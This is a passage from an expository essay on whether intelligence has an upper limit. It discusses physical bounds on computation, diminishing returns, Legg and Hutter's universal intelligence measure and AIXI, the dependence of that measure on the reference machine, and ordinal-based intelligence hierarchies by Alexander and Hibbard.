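Luuk describes the model as an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems. Even if we accept all its assumptions, it limits only how fast an agent learns. The slow agents end up with roughly the same gains as the oracle.

### Physical limits on memory and computation

Physics limits how much an agent can store and how fast it can compute. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information inside a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

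number of bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 what a computer of one kilogram and one litre could do if it used all its energy, including the energy of its mass, for computing. It would look less like a laptop than like a small piece of the Big Bang, at about a billion degrees.

| Limit for one kilogram in one litre | Value |
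|---|---|
| Memory, by Bekenstein's formula | about 1.6 × 10^42 bits |
| Memory of Lloyd's computer | about 2 × 10^31 bits |
| Speed of Lloyd's computer | about 5 × 10^50 operations a second |

A good laptop stores about 10^13 bits, so present machines are far below these limits. Lloyd later estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

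An agent of limited size and energy has a maximum amount of memory, so it would have to grow to accumulate knowledge endlessly. Larger agents take longer to consult their memory. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* mentions that signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. A signal would take at least a year to cross an agent one light year wide.

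Learning by replacement avoids the need for more memory but has a cost of its own. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, cites Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing one bit releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain's power of 20 watts could pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Li treats the principle as a limit on how complex an agent's changes of state can be, but it applies only to erasure. Computers can in principle calculate without erasing anything, by keeping a record that lets them run each step backwards.

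Such a computer could think about a fixed problem using very little energy. But new data need blank memory, so an agent that learns from them for ever must either keep adding memory or keep erasing it. At a constant temperature, erasing memory for ever takes infinite energy. Converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would provide enough to erase about 3 × 10^37 bits at room temperature.

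### Endless thought in an expanding universe

Erasing information takes less energy as the temperature falls, and an expanding universe cools. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson used this to argue that life could think for ever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a creature's speed of thought and the energy it uses for each thought both fall in proportion to its temperature. The creature must also hibernate for longer and longer periods, because cold bodies shed waste heat slowly.

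In a simple version, a creature thinks a million thoughts, halves its temperature, thinks another million, and so on. At each stage it thinks half as fast as in the previous one and is awake half as much of the time, so the stage lasts four times as long.

| Stage | Energy used | Total energy so far | Length of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 16 |
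| 10 | 1/512 | 1.998 | 262,144 |

The creature never uses more than 2 units of energy, but the number of its thoughts grows without bound, roughly like log t. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could last for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours.

A creature with a fixed amount of memory would eventually run out of new thoughts. Dyson therefore suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which the creature could set more and more precisely as the universe expands. Its memory capacity would grow with the logarithm of time, so it could accumulate knowledge endlessly.

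Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in 2000, two years after astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the acceleration continues, everything outside our own group of galaxies will move permanently out of reach, leaving a finite supply of energy. Space will also never cool below about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, because the horizon beyond which nothing can reach us gives off faint radiation. Once space reaches that temperature, the energy needed for each thought stops falling, so a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. At that temperature, the energy in our kilogram of matter would be enough for about 4 × 10^69 erasures.

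A civilisation could do only a finite amount of computing, whether or not it waited for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that it could do about 10^30 times as much if it slept until then. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that it would gain nothing by waiting, because it can already get rid of its disorder in ways that don't depend on the temperature of space.

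Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan would fail even if the expansion were not speeding up. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. A quantum system of limited size also has separate energy levels, and once it is cold enough it can no longer move between them in the small steps that Dyson's plan requires. Dyson replied that this argument works against digital minds but not against analogue ones, whose states change continuously. This part of the dispute remains open, but it matters only if the expansion stops speeding up. In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies found signs that the dark energy behind the acceleration may be weakening. If it faded completely, the lower limit on temperature would disappear.

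On the standard view, in which dark energy stays constant, learning cannot continue for ever, whether by accumulating information or by replacing old information with new. Accumulation has to stop because the region we can ever reach could hold at most about 10^122 bits, and replacement has to stop when there is no energy left to erase anything.

### Diminishing returns

People often give diminishing returns as a reason to believe in a ceiling. According to Scientific American, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that nerve fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres are too noisy to use, and the thinnest in the brain are already close to that. Doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up signals by only about 40 per cent. Laughlin nevertheless doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light. He thinks further investment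 would just bring smaller and smaller gains.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses diminishing returns to argue against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more on it. Thorstad sees no reason why machines doing AI research would escape this pattern, since it is caused by the problems rather than the researchers.

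Thorstad says explicitly that these reasons don't make such an explosion physically impossible. If every improvement takes twice as many resources as the last, progress slows but continues as long as the resources are available. Alexander's argument against an intelligence explosion relies on infinite ordinals instead of resource requirements.

One of Thorstad's reasons does involve a ceiling. If a tenth of a program's running time comes from steps that nobody can speed up, the program can never become more than ten times faster. But this limits only programs that need those steps, and another program might do the same job without them.

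Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But these ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Whether returns diminish can depend on the scale, as with the scores that Hutter rescaled.

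If an agent's resources are finite, diminishing returns can still greatly affect where it stops. Suppose its level rises by one each time its total computing doubles. With 10^120 operations, Lloyd's limit for the whole history of the universe, its level would stop rising at about 399.

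## The most intelligent agent in Legg and Hutter's theory

We learn little about intelligence itself from a limit on computing power if an agent with a bigger computer could go further. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) leave computing power out of their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

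### How the measure works

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on everything that has happened so far. An environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but a good learner would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

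The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result.

How to add up rewards over time is less obvious. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but the second catches up at step 640. Which one did better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate by allowing only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. The value V(π, μ) of an agent π in an environment μ is then the agent's expected total reward.

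There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give an environment with a Kolmogorov complexity of K the weight 2^(−K), just as Solomonoff's predictor does with its hypotheses. They want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward the same preference.

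The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), over all environments μ.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it could only play chess, and chess is one fairly complex environment among many. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations. A program that also plans ahead ranks higher still. In another example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest there for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two steps, but an agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom.

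### Why some agent has the highest score

The weights add up to at most 1 because Legg and Hutter measure complexity in a language where no program is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). The tosses can't begin with two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. No environment gives more than 1 in total reward, so no agent can score more than 1.

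No agent can score exactly 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the computable environments include "hell", which gives no reward whatever the agent does, and "heaven", which always gives the full reward. Both have some weight, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

A bound does not guarantee a maximum. For example, a game could give a reward of 1 − 1/n to an agent that first presses a button at step n. Waiting one more step always earns a larger reward, but never pressing the button earns nothing, so there is no best strategy. The game meets Legg and Hutter's condition, since its rewards never add up to more than 1. Leike and Hutter use a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less according to fixed weights with a finite sum. They also assume finitely many possible actions, observations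 and rewards. Under these conditions, a best agent must exist.

The proof starts with a series of agents whose scores approach the lowest upper bound. There are only finitely many first moves, so infinitely many of these agents share one. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to everything that could happen next, and so on. These shared moves define a new agent. For any number of moves, infinitely many agents in the series act as it does, and moves far enough in the future hardly affect the score, so the new agent scores exactly the bound.

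Legg and Hutter call the most intelligent agent under their measure AIXI. It starts with the weights 2^(−K) and updates them after each observation, much as Solomonoff's predictor does. It then calculates the expected reward of each action, averaged over all environments and allowing for its own later choices, and takes the best one. An agent's universal intelligence is this kind of average, so AIXI maximises it by definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising for this reason. Legg and Hutter say they derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is the best possible mind. We first have to decide whether the measure captures what we mean by intelligence.

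### A case with two environments

The agent with the highest score does not have to do best in every environment. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 2 bits and therefore weights of 1/2 and 1/4. The first gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first move is left, and the second does so if it is right. There are no other rewards, and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in.

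| First move | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Decided by a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The best agent goes left and scores 1/2. An omniscient being would score 3/4, just as it would win both prizes in the corridor with two doors. If the game had many rounds, AIXI would notice that going left had failed and switch. But only the first move counts in this game, so AIXI can't use what it learns from the result.

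Legg and Hutter accept that the intelligent choice sometimes loses. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. For the first twelve, anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player will therefore say yes to the thirteenth, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence.

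An agent with a lower score can also do better in the environment we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of self-driving cars. Google's driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, so passengers would be safer with it than with AIXI while AIXI was still learning about them. But Google's system would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving, and these make up most of the score.

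### How close other agents can come

Hutter's game examples show two kinds of ceiling, one that players of noughts and crosses easily reach and one that chess players can't reach in practice. AIXI's score is harder to reach than perfect chess because no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, however much time and memory it has, while a large enough computer could search chess to the end. Hutter concludes that in a computable universe agents can get closer and closer to the top but never reach it.

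Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before, and the agent can receive four different combinations of observation and reward. A table of AIXI's first ten moves, covering every sequence of combinations it could receive between them, has 349,525 entries. An agent that follows the table and then does anything at all scores within 1/1,024 of AIXI. Such a table exists, but no general method can fill it in. The agent also resembles Block's conversation machine, so it seems odd to rank it just below the most intelligent agent. Leike and Hutter say that no computable agent quite equals AIXI if rewards count less and less but never stop counting, though if rewards stop counting after a certain step, a big enough table can contain every move that matters.

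Agents at the top of such a scale could still differ. Hutter notes that some might be faster or have more information, and that an observer could record them and play the recording back in slow motion. If people were not far below the top, they might then be able to follow what the agents were doing.

Hutter doubts that people are so close to the top, but he cannot rule it out. Much behaviour that once looked irrational made sense once we understood what the person wanted, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. But people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and Hutter sees no good argument that the series ends with us. This is reasonable, though it extrapolates from three kinds of animal. Legg and Hutter are also unsure how well people would score across all computable environments. Much of the human brain specialises in information from our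 own senses, so a person might not score especially high, and some learning programs might do about as well. Nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

### Whether one scale is the right one

Hutter's alternative scale for chess, 1/(1 − I), has no upper bound because perfect play scores 1. The same formula would not remove the bound on universal intelligence, whose maximum is less than 1. If AIXI scored 0.9, the new scale would stop at 10. To remove the bound, we would have to use the distance from AIXI's score, as in 1/(0.9 − Υ). Agents that scored 0.89 and 0.899 would then get 100 and 1,000, and AIXI's score would be infinite, but the ranking of agents would not change.

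The formula 1/(1 − I) is less contrived than it may look, because it also gives the mean time between failures, which Ord cites as a scale that engineers use. If a system completes each task correctly with probability I, it fails on average once every 1/(1 − I) tasks. An infinite mean time between failures therefore means only perfect reliability at that kind of task, which may be quite an ordinary achievement.

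Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained one infinity at the edge and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came only from his choice of coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre. An infinite score may likewise come from the measure rather than the system. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either of them grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so we can ask whether progress is unbounded without choosing between them. The percentage of tasks a system gets right and its mean time between failures are not similar.

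The research organisation METR's widely used "time horizon" behaves much like a mean time between failures. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

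Hutter prefers the original scale partly because a score of 1 seems a thousand times better than 0.001, not infinitely better. But he also sees that slight differences can have large effects. In a society of agents close to AIXI, the one with a tiny lead might win every contest, as a sprinter can win by a hundredth of a second.

A better reason to keep the original scale is that it measures expected reward. If an agent tosses a coin at the start and then behaves like one of two agents that score 0.5 and 0.9, it will score 0.7, halfway between them. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the two agents score 2 and 10, but the agent that tosses the coin scores 3.3 instead of 6. Only rescalings that stretch or shift all scores equally preserve these averages, and such rescalings can't remove a bound. The original scale is therefore right for someone who cares about expected reward, apart from the choice of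 units, but someone who needs a system to run for years without an error has good reason to prefer the mean time between failures.

However, this argument assumes Legg and Hutter's cap on rewards. If an environment with a complexity of K bits could give rewards of up to 4^K, it could add up to 2^K to an agent's score even after weighting, and scores might have no upper bound. The cap makes rewards convenient to add up, but it isn't a finding about intelligence. The theory shows that there is a best agent if we score achievements on a bounded scale, but not that achievements themselves are bounded.

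### Changing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. If another machine made the second environment in the table simpler than the first, their weights would swap. The best agent would then go right, and the score of the agent that goes left would fall from 1/2 to 1/4.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. For prediction alone, changing the machine does little harm, since it adds at most a fixed number of errors. While a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of its own actions. For example, someone who believes that the restaurant across the road will poison them may never go in, and so never find out that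 the food is good.

Leike and Hutter prove this. They call a set of weights universal if it gives every environment in their class a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. Their class also includes environments that may stop responding, which Legg and Hutter leave out. Each set of weights has its own AIXI, an agent with the highest score under those weights.

- Take any computable agent π, any universal weights and any number ε greater than 0. There are other universal weights under which π's next action is the only optimal one after any history that π's actions fit, provided that π's expected future reward under the original weights is greater than ε.
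- For any universal weights and any ε greater than 0, there are other universal weights whose AIXI scores less than ε above the lowest possible score under the first.
- For any AIXI and any ε greater than 0, there are universal weights under which that AIXI scores at most ε, although the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent and any ε greater than 0, there are universal weights under which the agent scores within ε of the maximum.
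- If rewards stop counting after some fixed step, there are universal weights under which every agent has the maximum score.

To prove the first result, Leike and Hutter construct a special environment. While the agent acts as π would, this environment behaves like the weighted average of all the others. After the first departure from π, it gives no further reward. They give it a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the original weights by ε/2. While the agent follows π, the special environment and the original average predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the special one. Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.01 and π is the agent that does nothing, trying anything else is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

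In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, an AIXI of this kind might get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. The threat works only on agents that take later rewards into account, so an AIXI that maximized only its next reward would still predict well.

The third result follows from a more extreme version of the two-environment case. If AIXI's first move is left, we can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where going left leads to hell and going right leads to heaven. AIXI will then score at most 0.001, and any agent that goes right will score at least 0.999.

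Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that we can't exclude such machines by requiring that ordinary programs need only a few extra bits to run on them. When ε is 0.01, an ordinary program needs only 7 extra bits to run on the machine that makes AIXI imitate π. A program that translates in the other direction is also short if π is simple. So switching machines can completely change what the most intelligent agent would do, even when it is easy to translate programs between them. This counts against Legg and Hutter's expectation that a change from one simple machine to another will matter little. The requirement would exclude the machine that makes all agents equal, at least if they live long, because that machine needs an extra bit for every step of the agent's life. But we would need to choose a machine to measure the translations with, and how to choose a machine was the original problem.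 In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by studying how easily machines simulate one another, and proved that his method doesn't single one out.

One could try to avoid weights by using Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has it in any class that contains all the environments they consider, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes everything else. In the table above, both the agent that goes left and the agent that goes right are Pareto optimal.

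Another standard is that an agent should do well in the long run. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible performance tends to zero in every environment in the class, whichever machine we choose. AIXI doesn't achieve this. Legg and Hutter had written that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, but Leike and Hutter note that the theorem behind this claim doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments. To meet the standard, BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because nothing it could do from then on would be much better. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

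Each set of weights still has a highest score and an agent that reaches it, so their results do not remove the ceiling. But which agent reaches it depends on the weights, and every computable agent scores close to the maximum under some of them. Even if a preference for simplicity follows from first principles, as Genewein and colleagues think, it does not determine which environments are simple.

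### Bennett's upper bound

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) starts from Leike and Hutter's objection. Bennett thinks the problem lies in treating an agent as software. A program's behavior depends on the machine that runs it, so a claim about the program alone can't be objective. Bennett calls treating agents as software "computational dualism" and compares it to Descartes' view that an immaterial mind controls the body.

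Bennett's alternative starts from the possible states of the world and treats the agent as part of them. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. Any physical system, such as a particular computer, can register only some facts, and these form its vocabulary. A statement is a selection of facts from the vocabulary that can hold together. A task consists of some inputs, which are incomplete statements, and the correct ways to complete them. A policy is a statement that restricts how the system completes the inputs, and it is correct if it allows exactly the correct completions.

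When several policies fit the same experience, Bennett says that a learner should choose the weakest, the one compatible with the most statements. For example, a hotel guest may have opened her room door only in the morning. "Hold the card to the lock" and "in the morning, hold the card to the lock" both fit what she has seen, but the first is weaker, and it will still work in the evening. If a vocabulary has ten facts that can all hold together, a policy that specifies one of them is compatible with 512 statements, and a policy that specifies two is compatible with 256. Bennett doesn't need a reference machine to measure weakness, because it depends on what a policy rules out and not on the length of its description.

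Bennett equates intelligence with learning to generalise from as few examples as possible, so the upper bound for any task is the best combination of vocabulary and policy. The best vocabulary contains every fact, because that leaves the most room for weak policies. The best policy is the weakest correct one in that vocabulary.

Bennett says this bound is unattainable in practice, because we can only build systems with finite vocabularies, and too large a vocabulary could make tasks intractable. A world with only 300 possible states has 2^300 facts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bennett concludes that general AI will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed. The bound itself hardly supports this, since it gives no measure of how far below it people are or how close a machine could come.

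It is also doubtful that the bound is objective. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because anything else would imply that the world prefers some goals to others. But equal weighting is also a choice, and the no-free-lunch theorems show how much can depend on it. Bennett relies on an earlier paper for the claim that weaker policies are more likely to generalise, but this is hard to reconcile with the definitions given here. For each set of inputs, any policy allows exactly one set of completions, so it can be correct for at most one task with those inputs, however weak it is. So if all tasks are equally likely, weaker policies don't seem to have an advantage. The hotel guest is right to expect her card to work in the evening, but only because hotel locks are more likely to work all day than just in the morning.

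## Measuring intelligence by infinite ordinals

Every score in Legg and Hutter's theory is below 1, so the scale has a built-in upper bound. Using ordinals as scores avoids this. An ordinal is a number for a position in an ordering that may continue past infinity. Suppose we list all the odd numbers and then all the even ones: 1, 3, 5, …, 2, 4, 6, …. Counting from zero, the number 1 is at position 0 and the number 3 is at position 1. The number 2 comes after infinitely many others, at the first infinite position, which mathematicians write as ω (omega). The number 4 is at ω + 1.

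In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) ranks agents by the ordinals they can recognise, and uses the ranking to argue that a machine working alone can't design one more intelligent than itself.

### Programs that print programs

Alexander uses computer programs to represent ordinals. A program is an ordinal program if everything it prints is an ordinal program. A program that prints nothing qualifies automatically, and all other ordinal programs are built up from such programs, so a program that prints itself doesn't count. Each ordinal program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints.

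| What the program does | Its ordinal |
|---|---|
| Stops at once | 0 |
| Prints the program for 0 | 1 |
| Prints the program for 1 | 2 |
| Prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever | ω |
| Prints the program for ω | ω + 1 |
| Prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on for ever | ω·2 |
| Prints the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on for ever | ω² |

We can turn any ordinal program into one for the next ordinal by putting it inside a "print" command. Someone who only repeats this step can get from 0 to a million but never to ω. To reach ω, they have to notice the pattern and write a loop that does the wrapping for them. They can start the same loop from ω to reach ω·2, and from there to reach ω·3, but to reach ω² they need a loop that writes loops. They have to notice a new pattern to get from ω², ω³ and so on to ω^ω, and another to get from ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and ever taller towers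 to ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal greater than all those towers. Alexander leaves the program for ε₀ as an exercise.

Alexander conjectures that each step beyond all the earlier techniques requires strictly more intelligence than the one before. No single technique can produce every ordinal program. If some program printed all the ordinal programs and nothing else, it would be an ordinal program too, so it would have to print itself. Its ordinal would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

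### Adding axioms for ever

Logicians had tried using ordinals to extend formal systems long before anyone used them to measure machines. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. However, someone who trusts the system can add its consistency as a new axiom. The new system is stronger but can't prove its own consistency either, so they can repeat the step. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked what happens if we never stop. After stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, stage ω combines all their axioms, and stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that the system at stage ω is consistent.

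Turing found that stage ω + 1 is already enough to prove any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where the test is one a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. The proof depends on a trick, so the result doesn't provide the way round Gödel's theorem that it seems to.

To state in arithmetic that stage ω is consistent, we need a program that lists its axioms, and many different programs list the same ones. One might also check the even numbers above 2, and print "0 = 1" as an axiom if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, that never happens, and the program lists exactly the right axioms. We now add the axiom that this list is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture follows in a few lines, since any counterexample would have put a contradiction in the list. But nobody could tell that the program lists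 the right axioms without already knowing the conjecture is true. Turing called the theorem "of no value" for this reason.

He divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity, which is finding a way through the permitted steps, and intuition, which is judging directly that something is true. Proofs along the ordinals are mechanical except where someone has to recognise that a formula stands for an ordinal. Most of the difficulty is therefore hidden in the choice of path, because that one judgment requires all the intuition.

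Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, explain how Solomon Feferman took the idea further in 1962. He added stronger axioms at each stage: for any property that arithmetic can express and any number n, if the system proves that n has the property, then n has it. Every true statement of arithmetic is then provable along some path, at or before stage ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues sharpen this bound, showing for example that stage ω + 1 of a suitable path is enough to prove the twin prime conjecture, if it is true. No single path proves every true statement, because Gödel's first theorem applies to each one.

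Turing had considered calling one theorem deeper than another if it needed a larger ordinal. Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's result as largely negative, because it shows that this doesn't work when we may choose any path. If we allow only natural ways of describing ordinals, the tricks disappear and the ordinals do seem to measure how strong a system is. But nobody has a convincing definition of "natural", as Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) calls Turing's theorem a mixed blessing and notes that Turing had already suggested restricting the descriptions. He also saw the drawback that a single system then contains everything provable along the restricted path.

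### Alexander's measure

Alexander considers very idealised agents, each of which sits in an empty room and lists facts for ever. Everything the agent knows is true, and it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. A program could produce the same list. The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be ordinal programs.

An agent that recognised only the programs for 0, 1 and 2 would have an intelligence of 3. One that recognised the programs for all the finite ordinals would have an intelligence of ω. In practice, agents' intelligence increases in larger jumps. If an agent recognises the program for ω, and knows that putting an ordinal program inside a "print" command gives another ordinal program, it also recognises the programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, so its intelligence is at least ω·2.

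An ordinal is computable if some ordinal program stands for it, and every mechanical agent's intelligence is a computable ordinal. Let Q be a program that goes through the agent's list of facts and prints each program that the agent knows to be an ordinal program. Since the agent is truthful, Q prints only ordinal programs, so Q is itself an ordinal program. By definition, its ordinal is the agent's intelligence.

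The agent can't know that Q is an ordinal program, because its intelligence would then be greater than itself. Another mechanical agent could know everything the first one knows and also that Q is an ordinal program, and it would rank higher. So no mechanical agent is the most intelligent on this measure.

If an agent that no program could imitate recognised every ordinal program, its intelligence would equal the first ordinal that is not computable. This is the maximum for any agent, since the measure counts only ordinal programs. It is also a ceiling that no mechanical agent reaches, though for every computable ordinal there is a mechanical agent that ranks higher. Similarly, the existence of a best predictor of computable sequences depended on whether predictors had to be computable.

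Alexander had a further reason for not using ordinary numbers. A master designer might make an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but all less intelligent than the designer. If "significantly more" means at least one point more, this is impossible on a scale of ordinary numbers, because the machines' scores would eventually pass the designer's. With ordinals, the machines could be at ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and the designer at ω². Alexander sees no reason why a measure should rule out such a designer in advance.

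Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* finds a related problem in one version of universal intelligence. Certain agents all score 0, although in a sense some outperform others. The problem disappears if scores can be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small ones.

### Hibbard's hierarchy of environments

A scale of intelligence can lack a top without using infinite ordinals. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives less credit for success in complex environments, although these are usually harder, and that it counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn. Hibbard instead proposed a game in which a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 at every step, and the predictor wins the step if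 the choices match. The evader is a program that can use all the earlier predictions to try to avoid the next one. The predictor passes if it wins every step from some point on.

Evaders are harder to predict if they have more time to compute, so Hibbard sorts them into levels with increasing time limits. In one list of limits he suggests, evaders at level 150 take fewer than 50 × k steps to choose their kth bit once k is large enough. For the thousandth bit, that limit would be 50,000 steps. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

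Hibbard's time limits are all primitive recursive, like the languages in Gold's result. Any predictor whose own running time has a primitive recursive limit gets a finite score, and for each level, some such predictor reaches it. But some computable time limits eventually exceed every one on Hibbard's list. For any computable limit, some computable predictor learns all the evaders that run within it, so some computable predictors pass every level. They all get the same infinite score, even though one may learn many evaders that defeat another.

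Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares intelligence measures to ladders. In a good ladder, every agent has a rung it can't reach. Hibbard's ladder falls short because some agents can climb all of it. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, number the time limits with ordinals up to ε₀ instead. In the version that lengthens the ladder, an evader that has seen n predictions gets about n + 1 steps at level 0, 2n at level 1 and n × 2^n at level 2. Each new limit comes from applying the previous one n times in a row. At level ω, the evader gets the limit that level n would give it, which eventually exceeds every limit on Hibbard's list. The longer ladder separates more agents, but some computable predictors can still climb all of it.

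Alexander and Hibbard also prove that ordinary numbers can't measure how fast functions grow if scores have no upper bound and a function that eventually overtakes another must always score higher. If they could, we could choose functions with scores above 1, 2, 3 and so on, and combine them into a single function that eventually overtakes each of them. Its score would have to be greater than every whole number, which is impossible for an ordinary number.

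Hibbard's second version needs only whole numbers. Since the universe seems to contain a finite amount of information, he considers predictors and evaders with a fixed number of internal states. Level m contains all evaders with at most m states. Every such predictor has a finite score, and for each level there is a predictor that reaches it. By Alexander's standard, this is a good hierarchy, and it has no highest level.

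### The theorem about designers

Alexander's main theorem, which has a short proof, compares two of the idealised agents, X and Y. If X knows Y's program and knows that Y is truthful, then X is strictly more intelligent than Y.

1. X knows Y's program, so X can write a program P that prints every program that Y knows to be an ordinal program.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is an ordinal program.
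3. X therefore knows that P is an ordinal program.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than those of all the programs it prints, which is Y's intelligence. Since X recognises P, X's intelligence is greater than that.

For example, suppose Y recognises only the programs for the finite ordinals, so its intelligence is ω. Then P prints exactly those programs and stands for ω. X recognises P, so X's intelligence is at least ω + 1.

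X only has to copy Y's program into P and reason about the result. It doesn't need to run the program, which might take far too long. X could also use random numbers to choose among several designs for Y. If X knows that Y is truthful without knowing which design was chosen, it must know that every design is truthful, so all of them rank below X. The theorem also covers a machine that rewrites itself, with the old version as X and the new one as Y.

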